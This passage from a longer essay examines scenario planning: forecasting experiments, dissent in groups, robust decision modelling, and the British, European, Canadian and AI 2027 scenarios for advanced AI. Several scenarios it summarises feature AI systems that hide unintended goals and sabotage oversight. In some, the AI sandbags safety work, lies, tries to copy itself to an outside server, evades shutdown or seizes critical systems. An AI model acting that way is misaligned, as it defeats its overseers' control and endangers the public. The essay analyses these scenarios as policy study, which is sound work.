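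The scenarios seem to have made forecasts worse by giving students a reason for the latest random movement. Sales of "Product K", for example, fell from 123 to 99 in the last week, and its pessimistic scenario described a dispute with a supplier. A student could easily blame the dispute for the fall, forecast a further slump and ignore the optimistic scenario. People tend to read too much into the most recent figure even without scenarios. In the steadier series, a final week 10 units above average made forecasts about 11 units too high without scenarios and about 15 units too high with them.

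The students remained overconfident even with the scenarios. Only six of the 408 implied estimates of how much sales varied were too high. Yet they rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness. Participants' approval, such as staff saying they found a scenario workshop valuable, is therefore poor evidence that the exercise worked.

The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage in one respect, because nothing in them affected demand. Real warnings of a dispute with a supplier usually contain some information that a sensible planner would use. The result applies best to short-term forecasts with plenty of data, and less well to a thirty-year investment or a new kind of pandemic.

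Seeing opposite scenarios can also distort people's forecasts. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, by the same three researchers and two others, reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock index, assuming that a best or worst case had come true. Seeing the opposite scenario as well should not have changed these forecasts, but it made them more extreme. People who had seen both cases forecast a worse outcome for the worst case than people who had seen only that one.

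People may disregard the pessimistic case when they plan their own work. Newby-Clark and colleagues asked students to describe how they would finish an assignment due within three weeks. Some wrote a realistic account, some assumed that everything would go as well as possible, and some assumed the worst. The students then predicted when they would actually finish. Those who had written the worst case predicted about the same dates as the others and rated their own story implausible. None of the students expected to miss the deadline, but a fifth of them did.

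In a later experiment, people did take pessimistic scenarios into account when predicting how long someone else would take. If organisations behave like these students, a department is badly placed to judge a scenario in which its own plan fails, and an outsider should assess it. Studies of students and their essays are limited evidence for this, but the conclusion fits what happened in Israel's Southern Command, where officers dismissed an enemy plan to overrun their own division.

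### "Plausible" and "surprising"

Scenario writers usually avoid probabilities and ask for futures that are "plausible", which they expect to be a wider category than "probable". In the most common method, a team chooses two important uncertainties, imagines two extreme but plausible outcomes for each, and combines them into four scenarios. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether people interpret "plausible" more widely than "probable".

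Derbyshire and colleagues recruited 264 graduates online and gave them diagrams of the causes behind Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom. Participants saw the current figure, then gave a high and a low figure for a later date. Some were asked for "probable" figures, others for "plausible" ones and others for "surprising" ones.

| Wording | Average gap between high and low house price |
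|---|---|
| Probable | £66,000 to £85,000 |
| Plausible | £83,000 to £100,000 |
| Surprising | £174,000 to £213,000 |

Each row covers a simpler and a more complex diagram. "Plausible" widened the gap only a little compared with "probable", while "surprising" roughly doubled it. For Covid-19 deaths, "plausible" and "probable" did not differ significantly. "Surprising" again gave the widest gap, though some very large answers inflated the average.

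The participants were not experts, and the researchers did not test whether the wider ranges were more accurate. Still, Britain's official worst cases and the climate modellers' top scenario are both limited to what is "plausible". If the people writing these scenarios take "plausible" to mean "fairly likely", they will leave out some of the extremes they are supposed to cover. Asking them for a surprising case as well takes almost no extra effort.

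### Sincere and assigned dissent

When the CIA considered a permanent devil's advocate in the 1970s, some managers objected that everyone would know it was an act. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether that matters. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which participants discussed how much compensation to award in a case, not knowing that the researchers had scripted everyone else's arguments. Two of the others agreed with the participant that the sum should be low. In some groups, another member argued for a high sum, either apparently out of conviction or because the experimenter had openly asked for a devil's advocate. The arguments were the same in both versions.

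Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. After hearing a devil's advocate, they mostly thought of more support for the view they already held. Sincere dissent did more to make people think in new directions.

One possible explanation was that nobody knew what the advocate believed. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one known to believe the assigned position, one known to reject it, and one whose opinion was unknown. This time they measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The sincere dissenter did better than all three, including the advocate known to believe the position.

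In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. Nemeth adds that a majority's power lies in its unanimity, so one person who breaks it frees others to think for themselves, even if that person is wrong. An adviser who is wrong 49 times in 50 may still make others at the table think harder, a benefit that counting correct predictions would miss. But this benefit depends on discussion, and Israel's devil's advocates worked largely through memos.

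Assigned dissent may still be better than none. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Some groups used a devil's advocate and others used dialectical inquiry, in which members argue for opposing plans, much like the CIA's Team A and Team B. The groups with a devil's advocate worked from better assumptions but took longer to produce a plan. The study compared two artificial methods, since neither kind of group had a sincere dissenter.

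A director can't order an employee to disagree sincerely. Nemeth's results suggest finding employees who already disagree and inviting them to the meeting before appointing someone to argue the opposing view.

### Ranking plans by computer

Some planners rely on a model for much of the judging, simulating each plan under many scenarios to find a robust option. A vivid story can't sway the calculation, but people still choose the scenarios. The water authority's two plans illustrate why that choice matters. The table gives each plan's net gain in millions of pounds.

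| Scenario | Plan A (drains) | Plan B (dam) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary winter | +3 | −10 |
| Severe flood | −2 | −10 |
| Dam failure | −2 | +2,490 |

An analyst who tested only the first two scenarios would find Plan A better in both. With the dam failure included, Plan B gains £823m on average and Plan A loses a little. But counting how many scenarios each plan wins would still favour Plan A, which wins two of the three. The ranking therefore depends on both the scenarios and the scoring rule.

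Some water planners call this kind of test "scenario-neutral" because nobody has to say how likely each scenario is. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* questions whether such tests can be neutral. They are not, at least when the scoring rule is an average. A simple average over three scenarios gives each a weight of one third, so if one of them is a dam failure, the analyst has unintentionally treated it as a one-in-three event.

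McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, measured how much the choice of scenarios matters for a water-planning problem. The choice strongly affected each plan's robustness score but had relatively little effect on how the plans ranked, provided that all were tested against the same set. This is reassuring for an analyst choosing between ways of sampling the same uncertainties, but less so when one set includes a kind of event that another leaves out, as in the table.

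The choice of central scenario can also matter before planners rank their options, when a computer searches thousands of plans for good candidates. *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making* examines a method that originally searched under a single reference scenario. Such a search may miss plans that are slightly worse in that scenario but hold up better in others. When the researchers searched under several varied scenarios, they found more robust plans and a wider choice of trade-offs. Britain's pandemic planners narrowed their options in a similar way, though without a computer, and never included mass testing among their candidates.

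## The British government's AI scenarios for 2030

The British officials who wrote scenarios for AI started with 32 possible futures and published five, so they could also have left out the future that mattered most.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) had to work quickly because it wanted the scenarios ready for the international AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* (2023) introduced them about a week before the summit. GO-Science's full account, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), did not come out until April 2025.

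### From 32 futures to five

With help from more than 70 experts, GO-Science listed 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five broad ones: how capable AI becomes, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each of the five, it described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

GO-Science considered only plausible scenarios, which excluded one catastrophe, superintelligence, before anyone had counted the combinations. The capability scale stopped at an early form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Superintelligence, which would outperform every human at everything, went on a separate list of "wildcards" that GO-Science thought possible by 2030 but not likely. It suggested that officials use the wildcards as shocks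 to test their plans, so testing them against superintelligence was optional.

Next, GO-Science tested every outcome against every other and removed the combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. This method, called morphological analysis, is quick, but if experts decide that just two outcomes can't occur together, they remove all eight combinations that contain the pair, a quarter of the list.

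If the experts had ruled out heavy use of unsafe AI, on the plausible grounds that firms avoid tools they don't trust, they would have eliminated every future in which people rely on a dangerous system because it hides its faults. I know of no evidence that they made this judgement, but the method requires judgements of this kind.

Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. Voting for diversity can also exclude a catastrophe that everyone considers plausible, because experts may choose only one of two disasters that score similarly on the five scales, even if a government would need different measures to prevent each.

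GO-Science's account of its method does not list the 19 combinations that failed the plausibility test or the eight that lost the vote. The experts thought that high capability fitted best with tight control of access, poor safety and little international cooperation, but the published scores show that none of the five scenarios had all four features. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", capability was high and safety poor, but anyone could download the models. In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", a few companies controlled highly capable systems, but safety scored 4 out of 5.

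There may have been a good reason for this. The experts matched each outcome with high capability, but the outcomes may not fit one another. For instance, companies that control access to their models can also add more safeguards. The danger wasn't absent, since the Knife's Edge scenario included a system so general that nobody could evaluate it fully. But the combination missing in 2023 became the most dangerous scenario in the next edition.

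### The 2026 set

The Government Office for Science published its update in June 2026 with the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The update added job displacement as a sixth uncertainty, which raised the number of possible combinations to 64. The office describes the elimination and the vote as steps in making the original scenarios. For the update, it rewrote four of those and replaced the fifth.

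The scores below run from 1 to 5. A high score for security means safer systems, and a high score for displacement means AI replaces more workers.

| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slows | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | slows | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | continues | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
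| Transformation Economy | continues | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | accelerates | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, AI disappoints investors and changes office work without replacing many people. In Open Frontier, models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best models, and criminals use them. In Augmented Growth, the economy booms and people keep their jobs. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate the market, and only half of the workers AI displaces find new jobs.

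In Take-Off, AI systems begin to improve AI research themselves, and from 2029 they outperform experts at almost every mental task. The United States is in an arms race with China and neglects safety. During training, the leading system has picked up goals its makers never intended. It hides them, sabotages work that might limit its freedom, and by 2030 controls critical systems.

The 2023 paper found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from AI, but reported that many experts considered one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, AI would have to outpace the safeguards, gain control of critical systems and avoid being switched off. Less than three years later, the government included this danger in Take-Off, one of its five official scenarios. In that scenario, AI meets the first two conditions, and a leaked memo suggests that the system has tried to copy itself to an outside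 server.

Two other changes made catastrophe less prominent. The 2023 team had left out any largely benign future because its purpose was to test policy. The 2026 team added Augmented Growth to balance risks and opportunities, and made room by merging Unpredictable Advanced AI into Take-Off because the two overlapped. But in the older scenario harm came from misuse and accidents with powerful open models, and in Take-Off developers have stopped releasing open models. A government can, at least in principle, put inspectors inside one American partnership, but that would not control an open model that has already been widely downloaded. Open Frontier covers part of this gap, but with less capable AI. The new edition also has no list of wildcards.

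### What a department would prepare for

The office's "shared baseline" is also a baseline in the sense that all five scenarios leave out any new action by the British government. The OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* similarly offers its four scenarios as a baseline. To explain why it gives no probabilities, the office distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, which more data and calculation cannot remove.

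The office's key findings nevertheless contain forecasts, including that a few large companies will continue to dominate the most advanced AI until 2030. This makes the Open Frontier scenario, in which many companies and countries compete, look unlikely. An official who reads the findings first may therefore discount Open Frontier, even though it is the scenario with the most widespread misuse.

According to another key finding, AI could cause serious and perhaps existential harm unless governments act, and significant harm doesn't require a dramatic gain in capability. Cyberattacks, help with dangerous biology, systems outside human control, and dependence on AI could each cause it. This fits Open Frontier, in which rogue systems gather resources and evade shutdown even though progress has slowed. But only Take-Off centres on misaligned AI, and the existential threat appears only in a short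 outlook to 2040. None of the five scenarios describes a world where a catastrophe has already happened.

The office recommends three exercises. Officials can choose a future they want and work backwards to the steps that lead there. They can also test a policy against all five scenarios and look for actions that recur, or they can imagine a shock.

Testing plans against all five scenarios is valuable because it makes a department consider Take-Off at least once, whereas Britain's pandemic planners did not consider a large coronavirus outbreak. But looking for actions that recur across the scenarios can skew a department's priorities. Cyberattacks and changes to people's jobs feature in all five, rogue systems that evade control in two, and a deceptive system in charge of critical infrastructure in one. A department that ranked its options by how often they came up would fund cyber defence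 and retraining first, and might never work out how to run a hospital or a power grid after disconnecting the AI that runs it.

Cyber defence and retraining may well be the right first choices, since they would be useful in most futures. But counting the futures in which a measure is useful leaves out the size of the harm, which is how the water authority's drains could rank above its dam.

The shock exercise could correct this, since the office intends it for improbable events with a large impact. However, its example of an event that nobody expects is worldwide agreement on safety standards. The other two examples are a failure of the government's checks on general-purpose AI and large technology companies losing their lead. A failure of the checks could lead to a disaster, but officials would have to add the disaster to the exercise themselves.

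They would also have to supply the numbers. The pandemic planners had patient numbers, but Take-Off has no equivalent, such as how many days a payment system stays down. The office keeps its scenarios broad on purpose and asks each department what such a world would mean for its own area. That is a sensible division of labour if the departments do this work.

### What the health department did

The office reports that departments across government have used the scenarios to stress-test policies. It describes only one case in detail, from the Department of Health and Social Care.

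Health officials assumed that AI would be highly capable, because they thought the open question was how Britain would use it. They kept three scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. Then they interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry, and compared the scenarios' effects on the health system, social care, patients, staff and equality.

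This is evidence that the scenarios were used, and the health department kept the most dangerous one. But it changed what some of the uncertainties meant. It treated security as a question of whether rules can manage risk without making Britain less competitive, and international cooperation as partly a question of whether Britain builds its own AI or buys it. These are reasonable questions for a health department, but they are very different from the risk of an AI system that hides its goals. The department also dropped Open Frontier, the scenario in which dangerous biological knowledge would be hardest to contain, although it would have to deal with any resulting epidemic.

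The case study describes a method, but the office does not link it to any purchase, budget or change of plan. Hancock's health department had also held exercises and written down the lessons.

### The slow futures by December 2026

Two of the five scenarios assume that AI progress slows. But even a capability score of 1 on the office's scale means systems far more capable than those of mid-2026, with progress slowing only after 2028. The office also noted how fast AI had been improving. According to the research group METR, the longest software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026.

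By December 2026, parts of the slow futures already looked out of date. In both, AI in 2030 still struggles to produce new insights, and mathematics is not listed among the fields where it outperforms experts. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof uses a completely new construction, according to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Mathocalypse*.

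Other parts of the scenarios still fit the evidence. In the slow scenarios, AI speeds up AI research without fully automating it. OpenAI reported in November that its agents had completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In a test published in October by the research group Epoch AI, two leading models tried to match a recent training method invented by people. One achieved 15% of that method's gain and the other 2%.

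The slow scenarios are still possible, but AI has already passed the level they describe for 2030 in mathematics. The health department's decision to assume high capability looks sound. Planners who give the five scenarios equal attention spend two-fifths of it on futures in which progress slows, regardless of the evidence for a slowdown.

### Choosing for diversity

In July 2025, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues published *Advanced AI*, a set of scenarios for a European think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. The centre used the same basic method as the British office, with nine yes-or-no questions that give 512 combinations of answers. One was whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, and another was whether anyone had a dependable way to keep very capable systems aligned with their developers' goals.

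The centre's team discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and unlike GO-Science it published examples. It dropped futures in which powerful open models are not misused on a large scale, which it considered plausible but less useful to policymakers than futures with misuse. It also dropped futures in which alignment fails but AI has not sped up AI research, because less capable systems would pose less danger. GO-Science kept something close to that case in its Open Frontier scenario, which has rogue systems and slower progress. Because the team published its reasons, outsiders can spot disagreements like this and ask who is right.

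In Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the team explains that it chose its scenarios "not only for plausibility" but also to be diverse and thought-provoking. It ended up with five, each with two endings. In "Plateau", progress runs into limits, and the story can end either in a calm period of useful, affordable AI or in a wave of automated hacking with a model that anyone can download. Other endings include a war over Taiwan and AI systems that seize power. The paired endings are a good idea, because a reader who expects AI to plateau still has to think about a disaster. (The British set puts most of its disasters in a future that such a reader can dismiss.)

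The centre considered assigning likelihoods to its scenarios but decided against it. Like the British office, it advises policymakers to look for measures that would work in many futures. It also concludes that no "business-as-usual" scenario exists, since even today's AI will change work and institutions. Its slow scenario, Plateau, quickly became outdated. In that scenario, a shortage of investment holds back AI by late 2026. In reality, five American technology companies had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending by late October, according to a Bloomberg count reported by The Next Web, although that total includes some items unrelated to AI.

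### Choosing the neglected extremes

In March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a one-day workshop. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes the scenarios discussed there and makes recommendations, which do not bind the Canadian government.

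They combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers, which gives 30 futures. They chose five of these, favouring extreme ones because governments find them harder and tend to neglect them. "AI Stall" marks the lower limit, although they call it highly unrealistic. In "Precarious Precipice", capable AI stops just short of matching people at everything. The other three involve superintelligence. In one, rival powers each control their own; in another, a single power controls the only one; and in the last, nobody controls it.

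Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that people could control a superintelligence. They included the two controllable cases because some companies and policymakers are counting on them. Wack's team did much the same at Shell when it wrote out the three miracles that its managers' forecast required. The Canadian report also treats one actor's control of an obedient superintelligence as a risk of global tyranny, a danger that the British scores don't show. In the British scenario Transformation Economy, two companies control obedient systems, so security scores 4 and the harm is mainly economic.

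Their advice is also more urgent. They want governments to start preparing now for AGI or superintelligence within five years, and argue that ignoring the possibility would be irresponsible even if its chance were only 5%. That is a good argument for planning, but it doesn't show which measures are worth their cost. The 5% is the chance that such a system exists. If one in ten such systems caused a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe would be 0.5%. The one in ten is an invented figure, and they would put it far higher. A 0.5% chance would barely justify the water authority's Plan B, and perhaps not a more expensive plan.

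Some of their proposals, such as stronger cyber defences and better detection of new diseases, would also help in milder futures. Others, such as preventing anyone from developing superintelligence until a legitimate process has judged the risk tolerable, would mean giving up large benefits if the technology turned out to be safe. To decide on these, a government needs at least a rough idea of how likely each future is, which the workshop's scenarios don't provide. Because three of the five scenarios include superintelligence, a hurried minister could also get the impression that experts expect it by 2030, much as readers of climate studies took RCP8.5 for the expected future.

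## AI 2027 and the effect of one detailed scenario

The British office, the Centre for Future Generations and the Ottawa workshop each chose five futures and gave none of them a probability. The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, instead published a single story in April 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might overtake people at every mental task by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland ranks first on a forecasting leaderboard run by the research organisation RAND. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more fun to read.

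### The story

In AI 2027, an invented company called OpenBrain is a few months ahead of its rivals and concentrates on building AI that is good at AI research. By early 2026 its systems help it improve its algorithms 50% faster than it could without them. In mid-2026 China's leaders start merging the country's AI research around a company called DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the numbers, called weights, that make up OpenBrain's best model.

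In AI 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027. It runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which match 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times normal speed. Progress on algorithms becomes only four times faster, because experiments still have to wait for a limited supply of chips. But Agent-3 helps to build Agent-4, and by September 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person, make a year's progress every week.

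Agent-4 has also learned the wrong goals. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and except on a narrow range of checkable questions, the trainers couldn't tell honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Safety researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety work when they add random noise to it, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. The evidence isn't conclusive, and DeepCent is two months behind. In October somebody leaks a memo about the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company leaders and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

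The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, people lose control of the AI systems, and in 2030 those systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to pause. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down, and rebuild from systems whose reasoning people can read. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028 and does what its operators want, but those operators are a small group of executives and officials.

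The team wrote one period at a time until it reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started again. For 2025 and 2026 it mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. One of these trends came from METR, which found that the length of coding tasks AI could handle had doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Trends are less help once AI starts to speed up its own development, so for later periods the team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis. More than 100 people commented on drafts.

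The race ending of AI 2027, in which nearly everybody dies, was the team's best guess. They wrote it first, following what seemed most plausible, and then wrote the slowdown ending as the most likely way for people to stay in control from the same starting point.

### Mode and median

A forecaster's best guess about a date can be the mode, which is the most likely year, or the median, which is the date the event is equally likely to come before or after. For an event that could happen soon or take decades, the two can be years apart, as these invented figures show.

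| Arrival of superhuman AI | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 16% | 24% |
| 2028 | 14% | 38% |
| 2029 | 11% | 49% |
| 2030 | 9% | 58% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% | 78% |
| Later or never | 22% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. Someone with these beliefs can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while giving an 84% chance to some other year. For a minister, the most useful number in the table may be the 24% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, because it is high enough to justify precautions that take a year or two to set up.

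Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began writing in early 2024. By publication, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The year in the title was by then a mode rather than a median. Kokotajlo has since explained that the team considered moving the story a year later, but decided that rewriting it would take a long time and change none of the implications.

Each added detail also lowers the chance that the whole story comes true. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole has about an 11% chance. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland describes a trade-off between vague statements, which are more likely to be true, and specific ones, which are more useful. The team tried to make the scenario as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Readers, however, tend to find a story more likely when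 it has more detail, as Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters did when a story about Poland made a diplomatic break seem more likely.

*AI 2027* said it depicted one of many possible futures, and a footnote explained that its authors' medians were later than 2027. But most people remember a title better than a footnote. In November 2025 the authors added a paragraph about the mode to the introduction. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* then compared the old mode with a new median, which made the group's change of mind look bigger than it was. The group accepts some of the blame because it had not reported its old medians prominently.

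### How the dates moved

The same post gives both forecasters' medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Mid-2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
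| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland's median fell by 29 years in about four years, then rose by four years in nine months. These forecasters are careful and publish their reasons, but their estimates still change a great deal, so a plan that depends on any one estimate will soon be out of date.

The dates then moved earlier again. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from that summer, moved the dates slightly earlier still.

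By then the group had a simpler way to estimate the date. It assumes that *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, grows so that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, giving a date of spring 2028.

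The result depends heavily on the starting uplift. METR's study of working programmers found an uplift as low as 1.04, though METR thinks this estimate was biased downwards because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.04, with the other numbers unchanged, an automated coder arrives after about 44 months, in early 2030. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an uplift of 4, and the group infers a doubling time of about 3.5 months from such surveys. With those figures, an automated coder arrives after about nine months, in spring 2027.

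Kokotajlo was struck that this method agreed with two others, based on the length of coding tasks and on AI companies' revenue. But he had guessed the inputs for all three himself. The group acknowledges that it may have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, although it tried not to look at the results first. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasters would be.

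The update also states clearly for the first time that the forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without governments slowing it down. The forecasts are therefore baselines, and a reader who takes one as a prediction also assumes that no government will act, which is the mistake people made with RCP8.5.

### What came true by 2026

The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts real progress at about 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it includes and how it averages them. At 75%, a stretch that takes 20 months in the scenario would take nearly 27. The group calculates that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at that pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

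The chapter on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", held up well. AI 2027 put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leaders. One measure puts the gap at four months, which the group suspects is too low. The scenario's 12% figure for China's share of the world's computing power still seems reasonable to the group.

Other predictions were wrong. By mid-2026 China's leaders had not, as far as the group could tell, merged the country's AI projects. AI 2027 predicted that OpenBrain would be secure by then against organised cybercriminals and disgruntled employees, but the group doubts that Anthropic and OpenAI are secure even against their own AI agents. The group's biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. The survey it had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although the group thinks AI has become a much more prominent topic and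 wonders whether it chose the wrong survey.

This is a good record for a story written in early 2025, even allowing for the authors having graded it themselves. In August 2021 Kokotajlo had also written a shorter scenario that anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. But most of the predictions that people can check so far came from extending trends. AI 2027 describes its forecast as much less grounded after 2026, which is when, in the scenario, AI speeds up research fiftyfold and a system with hidden goals sabotages its overseers. A correct forecast about coding in 2026 makes a fast 2027 more believable, but it provides little evidence about what goals Agent-4 would have.

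### Objections and replies

Critics of the forecasting model had a strong case. The model allowed for *superexponential* growth in the length of tasks AI can do, meaning each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings take 5 divided by 0.1, or 50 months. The curve therefore reaches infinity in about four years, however short the tasks were at the start. If each doubling takes 20% less time, it gets there in 25 months. Much of the forecast thus depends on a percentage that nobody can measure well.

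One critic who worked through the code also showed that a graph the team had publicised did not represent the model's typical results. The team agreed, dropped one of its arguments for superexponential growth, and corrected the model in July 2025, which made its median forecast date about a year and a half later. The group now gives more weight to uplift, partly because people disagree strongly about the shape of the older curve.

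The authors also reply that they did not derive the story from the finished model, but wrote it in parallel with the supporting papers. The 2027 date came from Kokotajlo's median at the time, which rested partly on a crude early version of the model, and they used the later version mostly as a check. The forecast of computing power did directly shape the text. Because the story was not derived from the finished model, an error in the model's curve does less damage to it. But readers who assumed the published graphs had produced the story gave it more authority than it had.

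AI 2027 is also falsely precise, giving figures nobody could know. OpenBrain spends 6% of its computing power on running 250,000 copies of Agent-3, and the committee splits 6–4. AI 2027 argues that concrete numbers force writers to notice gaps in their reasoning and let others check them later, which the grading of 2026 supports. It gives one year for AI to go from automating most of a research engineer's work to surpassing people at everything, but says this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. That caveat appears only in an expandable box, while the story itself takes one year.

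The essay *My response to AI 2027* (2025) argues that in a world where AI can design a dozen undetectable biological weapons, other people would also have AI far beyond today's and could use it for defence. The race ending gives the new powers mainly to one side. One reply is that this side is much further ahead than any defender and, in the story, runs the defences too. That reply works only if one company's system pulls that far ahead of everyone else's.

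The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, later explored a world without such a lead. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two rivals only one month behind, instead of the three to nine months in *AI 2027*. The group wrote it because several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026.

The last objection is that AI 2027 could convince an American official that the United States must hurry, because in the story China steals American technology and stays two months behind. The authors reply that everyone dies in the race ending, that they prefer the slowdown, and that neither ending is a recommendation. But even in the hopeful slowdown ending, the American president adopts a strategy called "We win, they lose", and China's government eventually falls. A Chinese official reading that would have little reason to trust an American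 offer to slow down.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026), Thomas Larsen, another author, calls the present course a "really scary status quo", and the group asks for development over many years instead of one. This answers the charge that the group wants a race, but it may not reach people who read only *AI 2027*.

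### A rival central case

In the same month as the AI Futures Project's story, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed a great deal over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and organisations to adopt them, and argue that the later steps determine how quickly AI has its effects. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked.

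Narayanan and Kapoor offer their view as a description of today's AI, a prediction, and a prescription for how to treat it. Combining the three is risky, because someone who likes the policy may accept the prediction too easily. *AI 2027* kept its forecast separate from policy advice, but the advice came out more than a year later, when many readers had already drawn their own conclusions about what to do.

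The two pictures lead to different preparations.

| | Fast takeoff (*AI 2027*) | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|
| Where danger starts | Inside one company, before release | Mostly where people use or misuse AI |
| Time to react | Months | Years or decades |
| Access to strong models | Guard the weights closely | Spread access, since a few controllers create single points of failure |
| Useful early work | Inspect companies' internal systems, plan an emergency shutdown, negotiate with China | Strengthen cyber defences, report incidents, regulate hospitals and banks sector by sector |

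The advice conflicts in the third row. If a system like Agent-3 can help amateurs make a biological weapon, wide access could be a disaster. If AI is a normal technology, restricting it to a few companies gives them power over everyone else and keeps good tools from the people defending hospitals and power grids. A government can't fully restrict access and also keep it wide, so its choice depends on how likely it thinks each future is.

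Most of the other rows are compatible. In November 2025 members of both teams published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment, that companies should be more transparent, and that governments need the capacity to track what AI developers are doing. They also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself out of public view, would be bad, and that governments should watch for one. A minister who accepted the slower picture could still fund that monitoring, which costs little compared with restricting access.

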